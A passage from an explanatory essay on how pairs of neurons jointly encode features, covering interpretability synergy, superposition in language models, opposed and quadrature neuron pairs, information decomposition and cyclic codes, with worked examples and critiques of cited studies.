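This is interpretability synergy, the gain over the more interpretable neuron of the pair. It is different from informational synergy, which concerns what two neurons reveal about a feature. Index values in the paper are small negative numbers, and values nearer zero mean more similar images. If two neurons scored −0.020 and −0.018 and their sum scored −0.015, the synergy would be +0.003. If the sum scored −0.019, the synergy would be −0.001, even though the sum would be more interpretable than the first neuron.

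Most pairs had negative synergy, which is unsurprising because adding two unrelated neurons usually mixes their meanings. But Klindt and colleagues report that "a good fraction" had positive synergy. For the two highest-scoring pairs, they show the top images for each neuron and for the sum, and the images for the sum look more alike than those for either neuron.

Correlated neurons tended to have slightly higher synergy, but the relation was weak, and some uncorrelated neurons also produced a very interpretable sum. This fits the cat example, in which A and B are active together on cats but separately on cars and horses, so their overall correlation could be low. Correlation is also an unreliable guide to whether neurons jointly affect the output. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) scores groups of neurons in language models by the effects of removing them singly and in pairs. Groups of neurons with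 similar activations scored well below the groups that its own method found.

Klindt and colleagues also found a strong negative relation between a neuron's interpretability and the highest synergy it reaches with any partner. They conclude that pairing only dilutes a neuron that is already interpretable. That may be right, but the formula would produce much of this relation anyway. Synergy subtracts the better neuron's index, so a pair that includes a neuron with a high index must score even higher to show any gain. Even if the sums had random scores, the most interpretable neurons would show the smallest gains.

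They repeated the analysis on two sets of recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The first set covers 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, including 447 of faces. The second covers 159 neurons in a region that responds to faces, with 2,100 images of human and monkey faces. The overall pattern was the same in both. The distribution of synergies was skewed, and synergy was positively related to correlation and negatively related to the interpretability of single neurons.

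The macaque results show that the pattern is not limited to one classifier, but noise reduction could also explain them. Adding the responses of two sites that both respond weakly to faces cancels some of the noise in the brain recordings, so the top five images may all be faces when a few were not before. Synergy would then be positive even though neither site had a second meaning for the sum to suppress. The formula can't distinguish this case from that of A and B because it compares only the top images, not what else each neuron responds to.

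### How much of the result is luck

A layer of 256 neurons contains 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs. The best two of that many will look impressive even if the scores are mostly noise. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would usually lie about four standard deviations above the average, and about 33 pairs would pass a cut-off that admits only one chance result in a thousand. The real scores are not independent, since each neuron appears in 255 pairs, but a search this large can still produce high scores by chance.

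The index is noisy even though the network is deterministic. Each score depends on only five images, and a slightly different dataset would give a different five. Two of them may happen to share a colour or a background that has little to do with what the neurons detect.

The proportion of helpful pairs is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If II(a), II(b) and II(a + b) were three independent draws from the same distribution, II(a + b) would be the highest one time in three, so about 10,880 pairs would show positive synergy and the rest negative. Chance alone would therefore make most pairs worse and some better. Showing that the network tends to spread single meanings over pairs would require a larger share of positive pairs than chance predicts, or larger gains.

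The most direct way to test whether the best pairs scored high by chance would be to choose them using half of the images and recompute their synergy on the other half. If a pair scored high by chance, its synergy should fall towards the average for all pairs, which is probably negative. A pair with a real shared meaning should keep most of its advantage. Klindt and colleagues do not report such a test for the pairs.

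A second check would repeat the search in a network with random weights. Klindt and colleagues examined untrained networks, but they studied clusters of similar activation patterns, which involve many neurons at once, rather than pairs. In the trained network, these clusters were more interpretable than single neurons, and the same gap was already there before training. Training shifted what the images had in common from low-level properties such as colour towards class labels. If pairs behave as clusters do, some of their synergy comes from the images and the architecture and would appear in an untrained network.

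This concern extends well beyond pairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. It cites reports that several ways of explaining networks, including probing and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. An experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared the interpretability of directions in a small language model's attention weights with that of directions from randomly generated matrices. Most of the model's directions were no more interpretable than the random ones, though a minority scored much higher. A new method of reading the directions also raised the scores of the random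 matrices, so much of its apparent improvement did not come from the model.

For pairs, the corresponding test would compare the highest synergy found in the trained network with the highest found in each of many untrained networks, searching the same number of pairs in each. Comparing the best trained pair with an average untrained pair would be unfair, because only the trained pair would have been selected for high synergy. A similar search after randomly rotating the trained network's activations would test whether pairs of neurons have higher synergy than pairs of arbitrary directions.

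These controls would not show whether people find the sums clearer. The human judgements from Zimmermann and colleagues cover single neurons, so applying the index to sums assumes that the similarity measure works for them too. One could show raters the top images for a sum and for its two neurons without telling them which is which. Newer automatic measures would help with a larger survey. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures the polysemanticity of a set of examples and its clarity, meaning how obvious the common theme is. It compares these measures with human perception in user studies. A sum that isolates a shared meaning should score higher on clarity and lower on polysemanticity than either neuron.

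### Word pairs in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case in language models. They started from a known feature and looked for the neurons that represent it, using k-sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works poorly and one with k = 3 works well, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

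They applied this to over 100 features in the MLP layers of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, so the work is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration in real language models.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Social security" is two tokens, but its meaning differs from that of either word, so the model needs to recognise the combination. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each pair they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with the second word preceded by something else.

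Single neurons were less specific than they first seemed. For each word pair, many neurons separated these passages almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to the last token of both "prime factors" and "International Coven". This didn't show up in the original passages because they contained hardly any of the other phrases.

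Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security". Each is more active on the full phrase than on phrases that contain only one of the two words, but each also responds to other text, sometimes more strongly. When they added the three activations, "social security" scored higher than nearly everything else they observed. The other phrases that activate the first neuron mostly leave the second and third inactive. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

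Word pairs suit this kind of code because only one of them can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. Alternating interference is the difficulty of telling one feature from another when only one is present, as with a cat and a car. Simultaneous interference arises when several features are present at once, as with the car and the horse, and is harder for a network to handle. If two independent features each occur in a proportion p of inputs, the chance of alternating interference is roughly proportional to p, and the chance of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Simultaneous interference cannot occur between word pairs ending at the same token.

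The selection problem is larger here in one respect, because an MLP layer in the one-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between passages with and without the feature, then searched those for the best group. With so many candidates, some group would fit any five examples by luck. But luck is a much less plausible explanation here than for the top image pairs, because the researchers had thousands of labelled passages for each word pair and scored the probes on passages they had not used for training.

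They also tested whether arbitrary directions through the activations would work as well as neurons. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix to produce new axes, each a mix of all the neurons, and trained one-axis probes on the most promising ones. Averaged over five random matrices, the best 50 random axes predicted the word pairs less well than the best 50 neurons. The model therefore seems to use individual neurons, or sparse groups of them, for these features. This control does not measure how well the same probes would do on neurons in an untrained model.

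The network may also use more than three neurons for "social security". A classifier needs only enough neurons to separate the phrase from others, whereas the network benefits from separating them by a wide margin. When Gurnee and colleagues increased k, the probe's error on new passages kept falling for a while and then levelled off abruptly. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses. They also warn that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons because others in the group carry the same information.

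An accurate sum does not guarantee that the neurons share a meaning. A probe for "athlete" might add one neuron for footballers, one for baseball players and one for ice hockey players. The sum would be high for any athlete, though each neuron has its own narrower meaning. Gurnee and colleagues point out that checking which neurons are active together can reveal this case. Only one of these neurons fires for each athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire on the phrase. That check fails for a feature such as "living female soccer player", which a model might represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. All three would fire together on the right person, and a three-neuron probe would work far better than any single neuron, even though each neuron has a different meaning.

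## Pairs that encode by difference or by combination

Adding two neurons' activations strengthens whatever both respond to, and subtracting one from the other removes it. If neuron A responds equally to cats and cars, and neuron B responds just as strongly to cars but not to cats, A − B is high for cats and zero for cars. A difference can also be negative, so two neurons can represent a signed quantity even if neither neuron's activation ever falls below zero.

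### Opposed neurons

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative total, so on its own it can represent only half of a signed quantity x, such as how far an edge tilts to the right (positive) or left (negative) of vertical. A neuron with the opposite weights represents the other half. Subtracting the two activations recovers x, and adding them gives its size without the sign:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

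|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An edge with x = 0.6 produces the activations (0.6, 0), and one with x = −0.4 produces (0, 0.4). In a plot of one neuron's activation against the other's, every point lies on an axis. The imagined "pointed" and "rounded" neurons would produce the same pattern, because no image can excite both at once.

A later neuron with different weights, such as 1 and 0.5, would respond to a tilt in either direction, but twice as strongly to a rightward tilt.

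Many language models replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smoother function that multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Subtracting the outputs of two opposed GELU neurons still recovers x exactly, because Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1. Adding the outputs only approximates |x|, giving 0.68 when x is 1 and 1.91 when x is 2.

Neurons can also be opposed in their effects instead of their tuning. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes two such neurons in the last two layers of GPT2-medium. Each neuron adds a vector to the model's running state, and the two vectors point about 152° apart (a cosine of −0.886). When the researchers fixed one neuron at higher activations, the model's next-token predictions became less certain, though the ranking of candidate tokens hardly changed. Raising the other neuron's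 activation made the predictions more certain. The researchers also found an even more opposed pair in GPT2-small.

These neurons have opposite effects on the model's confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that they respond to the two halves of one input. They are also in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered uncertainty, so even its role may be more complicated than the pair suggests.

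### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in which opposed pairs could form. In their simpler toy models, a ReLU in the hidden layer was only an obstacle, and training tended to shift the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU, which was to output |x| for every input feature x. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. The network computed

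h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where h holds the hidden activations, W₁ and W₂ are separately learned weights and b is a bias. Training reduced the squared difference between each output and the correct absolute value, with more weight on the more important features.

With three features and six hidden neurons, the network learned the expected solution. Each feature had one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the output added the two. The sizes of the weights varied without affecting the result, because doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight cancel out.

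They then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 separate pairs. When features were present 30% of the time or more, each neuron represented a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons mixed many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would not reveal the mixing.

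In one of the networks, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that worked in pairs to limit the damage from mixing. One neuron reads two features with unequal weights, 2 and −½, and sends its activation to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. It handles the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂:

| Input | Hidden activation | Sent to output 1 | Sent to output 2 | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
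| x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 and 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |

Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength. The second feature barely disturbs the first output, but the first feature produces a large false signal of 3.2 at the second output. Another neuron suppresses this false signal. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁) and its weight to output 2 is −5. It then contributes −4.0 in the first row, which brings the total to −0.8. The output's ReLU turns this into zero, the correct answer.

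The correction can cause an error when both features are present. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.8, the mixed neuron's activation is 2.0, so it sends 4.0 to output 2. The suppressing neuron cancels all of it, so output 2 is 0 instead of 0.8. If features are rare, this error is also rare, whereas without the suppression the network would be wrong every time x₁ was positive.

The suppressing neuron would look strange by itself, because it responds to x₁ but has a strong negative effect on an unrelated output. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) distinguishes inhibition that a function needs from inhibition that exists only because features share neurons. In a toy model, researchers can tell the two apart because they know the correct computation in advance, but in a large network they usually don't.

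It is also easy to misjudge whether a small network computes more functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) discusses a 2025 network that had to compute more ReLUs than it had hidden neurons. Later analysis found that it did not do so in superposition. A version trained on the fourth power of the error probably does compute in superposition. Doubling an error multiplies this loss by 16, compared with four for squared error, so ignoring some features completely is a worse strategy. The paper also claims that until very recently no toy model of computation in superposition had arisen through training. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Elhage and colleagues concluded from the absolute-value network, so their result is better evidence for the opposed pairs than for the general claim about superposition.

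### A pair that closes quotation marks

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a clear pair of neurons in a language model trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had few connections. In one of their 20 test tasks, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

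Two neurons in the model's first MLP layer provide the information. Neuron 985 detects opening quotes but doesn't distinguish single from double, since it is positive on both. Neuron 460 does distinguish them, because it is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. (These are GELU neurons, whose activations can fall slightly below zero, to about −0.17.) However, neuron 460 doesn't indicate where in the text the model should look for the quote type.

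An attention head in layer 10 combines the two. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and copies the weighted average of the values.

Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. At the end of the text the query is always positive, so the opening quote gets the highest score. Suppose it scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0. The opening quote then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for every other token, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94, which favours the matching closing quote. Without the detector, all ten tokens would have equal weight and the output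 would be only +0.1 or −0.1.

The head needs the detector as well as the classifier because it computes its keys as weighted sums, which can't take an absolute value. It therefore can't use the classifier alone to detect quotes, which are indicated by values far from zero in either direction. The model could instead have had one neuron for double quotes (D) and one for single quotes (S). The detector would then be D + S and the classifier D − S, so the two pairs carry the same information along different axes.

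The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons, its key and its value have 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. When Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside each task's circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task. Fixing only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance. On ordinary training text, some of the nodes kept a single meaning and others didn't.

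This is strong evidence about one sparse model but much weaker evidence about ordinary ones. The zero weights discourage a network from spreading a concept over many neurons, so the tidy pair is partly due to the training method. Circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall performance were about 16 times larger. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they examined by hand because the circuits seemed simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

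Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them. For a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single-quoted string, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. The ordinary model therefore has a direction in its activations that affects the choice of quote, but this direction may involve many neurons.

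Even in the sparse models, most connections don't have such a simple meaning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual weights from one of Gao and colleagues' models and had a language model describe when each weight mattered. The descriptions were reliably accurate on new text for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

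### Copies, AND and XOR

The two quotation-mark neurons each have a clear meaning. In other pairs, the feature depends on the combination of activations, and each neuron's contribution changes with the other's activation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten features and five neurons that stored three of the features in two neurons this way. One feature turns on both neurons, another turns on only the first, and a third turns on only the second. Activity in the first neuron is therefore ambiguous unless we also know whether the second is active.

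Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a feature Y in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A feature that is present half of the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a neuron A and the feature is the average reduction in uncertainty from knowing A's activation:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. For a pair of neurons A and B, I(A, B; Y) is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing both activations.

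Suppose neurons A and B are each on (1) half of the time and off (0) the other half. If both copy the feature, each provides 1 bit about it, and together they provide only 1 bit. In the remaining cases, A and B are independent of each other.

If neurons A and B are independent and each is on half the time, a feature that is present only when both are on (AND) is present a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The feature is always absent when A is off and present half the time when A is on, so knowing A leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. A therefore provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the feature. B provides the same amount, and the two together provide all 0.811 bits.

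If the feature is present when exactly one of A and B is on (XOR, or "exclusive or"), it is present half of the time. Knowing the state of A leaves that chance at one half, so A alone gives no information about the feature, and neither does B alone. Knowing both states is enough to tell whether the feature is present.

| Feature | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
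| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) gives a biological version of XOR. Two neurons connect to a third, which fires when a bar excites exactly one of them, but not when a long bar excites both.

A weighted sum with a threshold can detect AND, because A + B exceeds 1.5 only when both neurons are on. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can compute the ANDs of all pairs of features with fewer neurons than features. But no weighted sum with a threshold can detect XOR, the task in the loudness-and-contrast example from the first section. If w₁A + w₂B + c were positive when exactly one neuron is on and zero or negative otherwise, then w₁ + c and w₂ + c would both be positive, and so would their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. But c (both neurons off) and w₁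 + w₂ + c (both on) would each be zero or negative, so their total, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, could not be positive.

Two later ReLU neurons solve the problem. Both add A and B, but one starts to respond only when the total exceeds 1:

| A | B | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) | First minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

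The final column, ReLU(A + B) − 2ReLU(A + B − 1), is exactly XOR. It is another code by difference, in which the AND neuron again inhibits the output with a weight of −2. Removing this inhibition would break the computation even in a network with more neurons than it needs.

As in the first section, how many neurons a feature needs depends on the readout. ReLU(A + B) takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the feature is present only at 1, so this neuron alone provides the full 1 bit of information about the feature. But a single threshold can't separate 1 from both 0 and 2, so a linear readout also needs the AND neuron, even though that neuron adds no information.

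### Dividing information into parts

Besides the redundant information that both neurons carry and the synergistic information that only the pair provides, one neuron can have unique information that the other lacks. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure each part. With R for redundancy, U for unique information and S for synergy, the parts must satisfy

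I(A; Y) = R + U_A

I(B; Y) = R + U_B

I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

There are only three equations for four unknowns, so ordinary information theory doesn't determine the answer. Subtracting the first two equations from the third fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

Synergy minus redundancy is −1 for copies, 1 for XOR and 0.189 for AND. If no part of the information can be negative, copies must be entirely redundant and XOR entirely synergistic. For AND, redundancy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.311, which puts synergy between 0.189 and 0.5.

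There are reasonable arguments for both ends of this range. One could argue that the two neurons share nothing because they are independent. But either neuron being off is enough to rule out the feature, so when both are off, each indicates on its own that the feature is absent.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common choice that sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). For AND, this gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. This is the largest redundancy the equations allow, so the synergy is also the largest possible.

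Another definition of synergy is the information lost when one changes how the neurons vary together but keeps each neuron's own relation to the feature. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this definition. In the AND case, each neuron is on in a third of the cases where the feature is absent, but never at the same time as the other. Suppose one rearranges those cases so that both neurons are on in a third of them and both are off in the rest. Each neuron's relation to the feature is unchanged, but the two are now identical and provide only 0.311 bits together. The lost half bit is the synergy, the same value the simpler formula gives.

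The definitions disagree about a feature with four values, one for each combination of two independent neurons' responses. For example, one neuron might represent shape and the other colour, where the feature is shape and colour together. Each neuron provides 1 bit about the feature, and the pair provides 2. The simpler formula yields 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the neurons represent different things. The rearrangement method yields 1 bit of unique information for each neuron, with no redundancy or synergy.

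Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, describe how this example counted against Williams and Beer's original measure, which also found 1 bit of redundancy. Many people find that result absurd, but intuitions become less clear if one renames the four combinations A, B, C and D, because the target then no longer looks like two separate bits. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches, with no consensus, and some of the properties people want from a measure contradict each other. Some approaches allow negative parts, which their supporters interpret as misinformation about the target.

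Anyone who calls two neurons "synergistic" should therefore say which definition of synergy they are using. The choice hardly matters for XOR, but for AND it can change the calculated synergy by more than a factor of two.

### Measuring synergy in trained networks

Real activations are rarely just on or off, so researchers have to group them into ranges or fit a distribution before they can estimate information. The number of parts in the decomposition also grows extremely fast with the number of neurons. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition infeasible for six or more variables.

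Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used a single summary, called O-information, instead. For n variables Z, which in their case were some neurons and the correct label, it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. With two neurons and a feature, Ω is R − S, so it is 1 for copies, −0.189 for AND and −1 for XOR. Computing Ω doesn't require choosing among the disputed definitions of redundancy and synergy, because it never separates the two. But a value near zero can mean that both are large or that both are absent.

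Clauw and colleagues trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer they searched for the most redundant and most synergistic groups of every size. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. They then retrained only the neurons in the most synergistic groups. Accuracy fell less than when they retrained neurons chosen at random or by how much information each carried on its own about the label.

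Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny. Even so, 20 neurons form 38,760 groups of six, so the most extreme groups would look unusual by chance. The researchers report no comparison with untrained networks. Their estimate also treats the rescaled variables as if they came from a multivariate normal distribution, which depends only on correlations between pairs. In XOR those correlations are all zero, so the method would find no synergy there. The synergy it did find must show up in correlations, as when one neuron's activation helps cancel irrelevant variation in another's.

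Two other papers, both from 2022, applied the full decomposition to neurons. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* uses it to measure how many neurons one must read together to distinguish the values of a target. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* considers networks that learn several tasks and can either use separate neurons for each task or reuse the same neurons in different combinations. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy increases as networks learn more diverse tasks.

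The most extensive recent measurements cover attention heads instead of neurons. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had several language models generate 100-token answers and recorded the overall size of each head's output at every token. They measured how much information the activity of each pair of heads gave about the pair's future activity, jointly and separately. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy was relatively high in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern in its experts, parts of the model that it activates only for some tokens. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

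Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads did. So the measure identifies parts of the model that matter, but this doesn't show that those parts encode features by combination. The measure uses the size of each head's output and leaves out its direction, which carries most of its meaning. The scores are differences between ranks, so they show which heads are more synergistic than others but not how many bits of synergy there are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built on the redundancy formula that treats independent shape and colour neurons as partly synergistic. The target here is the future of both heads, so two heads that each predict only their own future resemble the shape and colour pair, and the formula may treat them as partly synergistic too.

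*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy in every measured group of three heads in three language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Those heads were in early layers, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found mostly redundancy, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Measuring pairs can also miss larger combinations. If a feature is present when an odd number of three independent neurons are on, no single neuron or pair provides any information about it, but all three together provide 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas therefore say the results for attention heads measure only pairwise synergy.

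### Whether networks store interactions separately

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks use the same neurons to store both which concepts are present ("feature identity") and what those concepts mean in combination ("feature integration"). For instance, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". If this is right, some polysemantic neurons represent relationships between concepts, which a list of separate directions would miss.

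Claflin tested the idea on one middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features reconstructed the layer's activations, and a second component used the same features to predict the autoencoder's errors. One part of this component was a weighted sum of the features. The other part summed products of pairs of features, so it could respond to two features together in a way that no weighted sum can.

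The second component reduced the reconstruction error by about 23%. When Claflin trained everything together, the error was 41.3% lower than with the autoencoder alone. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also distorted its predictions about half as much as before.

Most of this improvement came from the weighted sum rather than from interactions. In the first version, the weighted sum made up about 95% of the correction. In the jointly trained version, the weighted sum alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so the products added only about one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges this overlap and suggests that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the missing combinations as ordinary features. The comparison also favours the new design because about a third of its parameters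 are in the added parts, which the plain autoencoder lacks.

Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behaviour by changing one "integration" feature and measuring the probabilities of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words. The combined effect of formality and emotion differed from the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.027). But of 7,500 features, this one responded most strongly to the differences between the test texts, so a result at this significance level needs repeating. Claflin could not work out what the integration features meant, because words such as "that" and closing brackets activated them most.

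Even a large contribution from the products would not show that the network stores combinations in a separate way. For neurons that are either on or off, A × B is the same as A AND B. An earlier layer could have computed this AND and stored it along its own direction, like any other feature. If the autoencoder missed that direction, the product of the two features would predict the missing part perfectly.

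## Pairs that encode a position on a circle

Months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles, and a single neuron's activation represents cyclic quantities poorly. If the activation were the month's number, from 0 for January to 11 for December, those two months would be at opposite ends of its range even though they are adjacent. If the activation rose and fell smoothly over the year, the same value would correspond to two times of year, as with the joint-angle neuron in the first section.

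### Two coordinates for a cycle

A second neuron removes the ambiguity. For month m, let the two activations be

A = cos(2πm/12)

B = sin(2πm/12)

Activation A is 0.5 in both March (month 2) and November (month 10), but B is 0.87 in March and −0.87 in November, so the sign of B distinguishes the two months. When A is plotted against B, the months lie on a circle, with consecutive months 30° apart.

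The angle of the point (A, B) gives the month, and its distance from the origin, √(A² + B²), gives the strength of the signal. The point (0.25, 0.43) still represents March, but at half strength. The origin has no angle, so it doesn't represent any month.

A later neuron can pick out one month with a weighted sum. If its weights are the cosine and sine of a preferred angle θ₀, the sum is r·cos(θ − θ₀), where r is the strength and θ is the actual angle. A neuron that prefers March computes 0.5A + 0.87B. With r = 1, this sum is 1 in March, 0.87 in February and April, and −1 in September.

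Neurons A and B each provide, on their own, 2.75 of the 3.58 bits needed to identify one of twelve equally likely months. By the formula in the previous section, redundancy exceeds synergy by about 1.9 bits. A measure of net synergy would therefore miss this pair, even though neither neuron alone can identify every month.

The scheme needs negative activations, which a ReLU neuron can't produce. If A and B both pass through a ReLU, July, August, September and October all become (0, 0). Adding a constant to both activations would keep them positive, but a change in strength that scaled the constant too would then look like a change of month. Such scaling would preserve only the ratio of the two activations, and the ratios of two non-negative activations range only from one axis to the other, so they can't form a closed loop.

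Three neurons do have room. Give them preferred angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and let each have activation 1 + cos(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred angle. The coordinates are then

A = ⅔(a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃)

B = (a₂ − a₃)/√3

The added constant cancels because the weights in each line sum to zero. In March the activations are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which give A = 0.5 and B = 0.87 as before. Without the constant, three ReLU neurons are not enough, because February and December would both produce (0.87, 0, 0). Four neurons at 90° intervals are enough without the constant. They form two of the opposed pairs from the previous section, and subtracting one activation from the other in each pair recovers A and B exactly.

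### Quadrature pairs in vision

Vision scientists were already using pairs like A and B in the 1980s. A simple cell in the visual cortex responds best to a bar or stripe at a certain angle and position. The usual model is a filter that multiplies the brightness at each point by a striped pattern of weights and adds the results. Two filters form a quadrature pair if they differ only by a quarter-cycle shift.

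For a striped image of contrast c at position θ within the cycle, the two filters' outputs are c·cos θ and c·sin θ. The sum of their squares is c², wherever the stripes lie. At a contrast of 0.8, for example, the outputs are (0.8, 0) at 0° and (0.4, 0.69) at 60°, and the squares sum to 0.64 in both cases. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave roughly this way, responding to a bar at their preferred angle even if it moves slightly.

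In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) applied the idea to movement. A bar moving to the right traces a slanted line on a plot of position against time, and a filter with a matching slant responds to that movement. The filter's output rises and falls as a striped pattern drifts past, but squaring and adding the outputs of a quadrature pair gives a steady value, the motion energy. A further opponent stage subtracts the energy for one direction from the energy for the opposite direction. Motion energy keeps the strength of the pair's response and ignores its angle, whereas the month readout of the same kind of pair keeps only the angle.

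Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1991) compared the model with direction-selective complex cells in the cat. The main alternative was the Reichardt detector, an earlier model of motion detection. Some versions of the two models have mathematically identical final outputs, but no stage of the Reichardt detector matches the basic energy stage. Recordings from cells at that stage could therefore distinguish between the models.

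### Modular addition

A network can also add two positions on a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small one-layer transformers do this. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The main network was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It first memorised them, and began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

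The method rests on two identities, in which w is a fixed angle per step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

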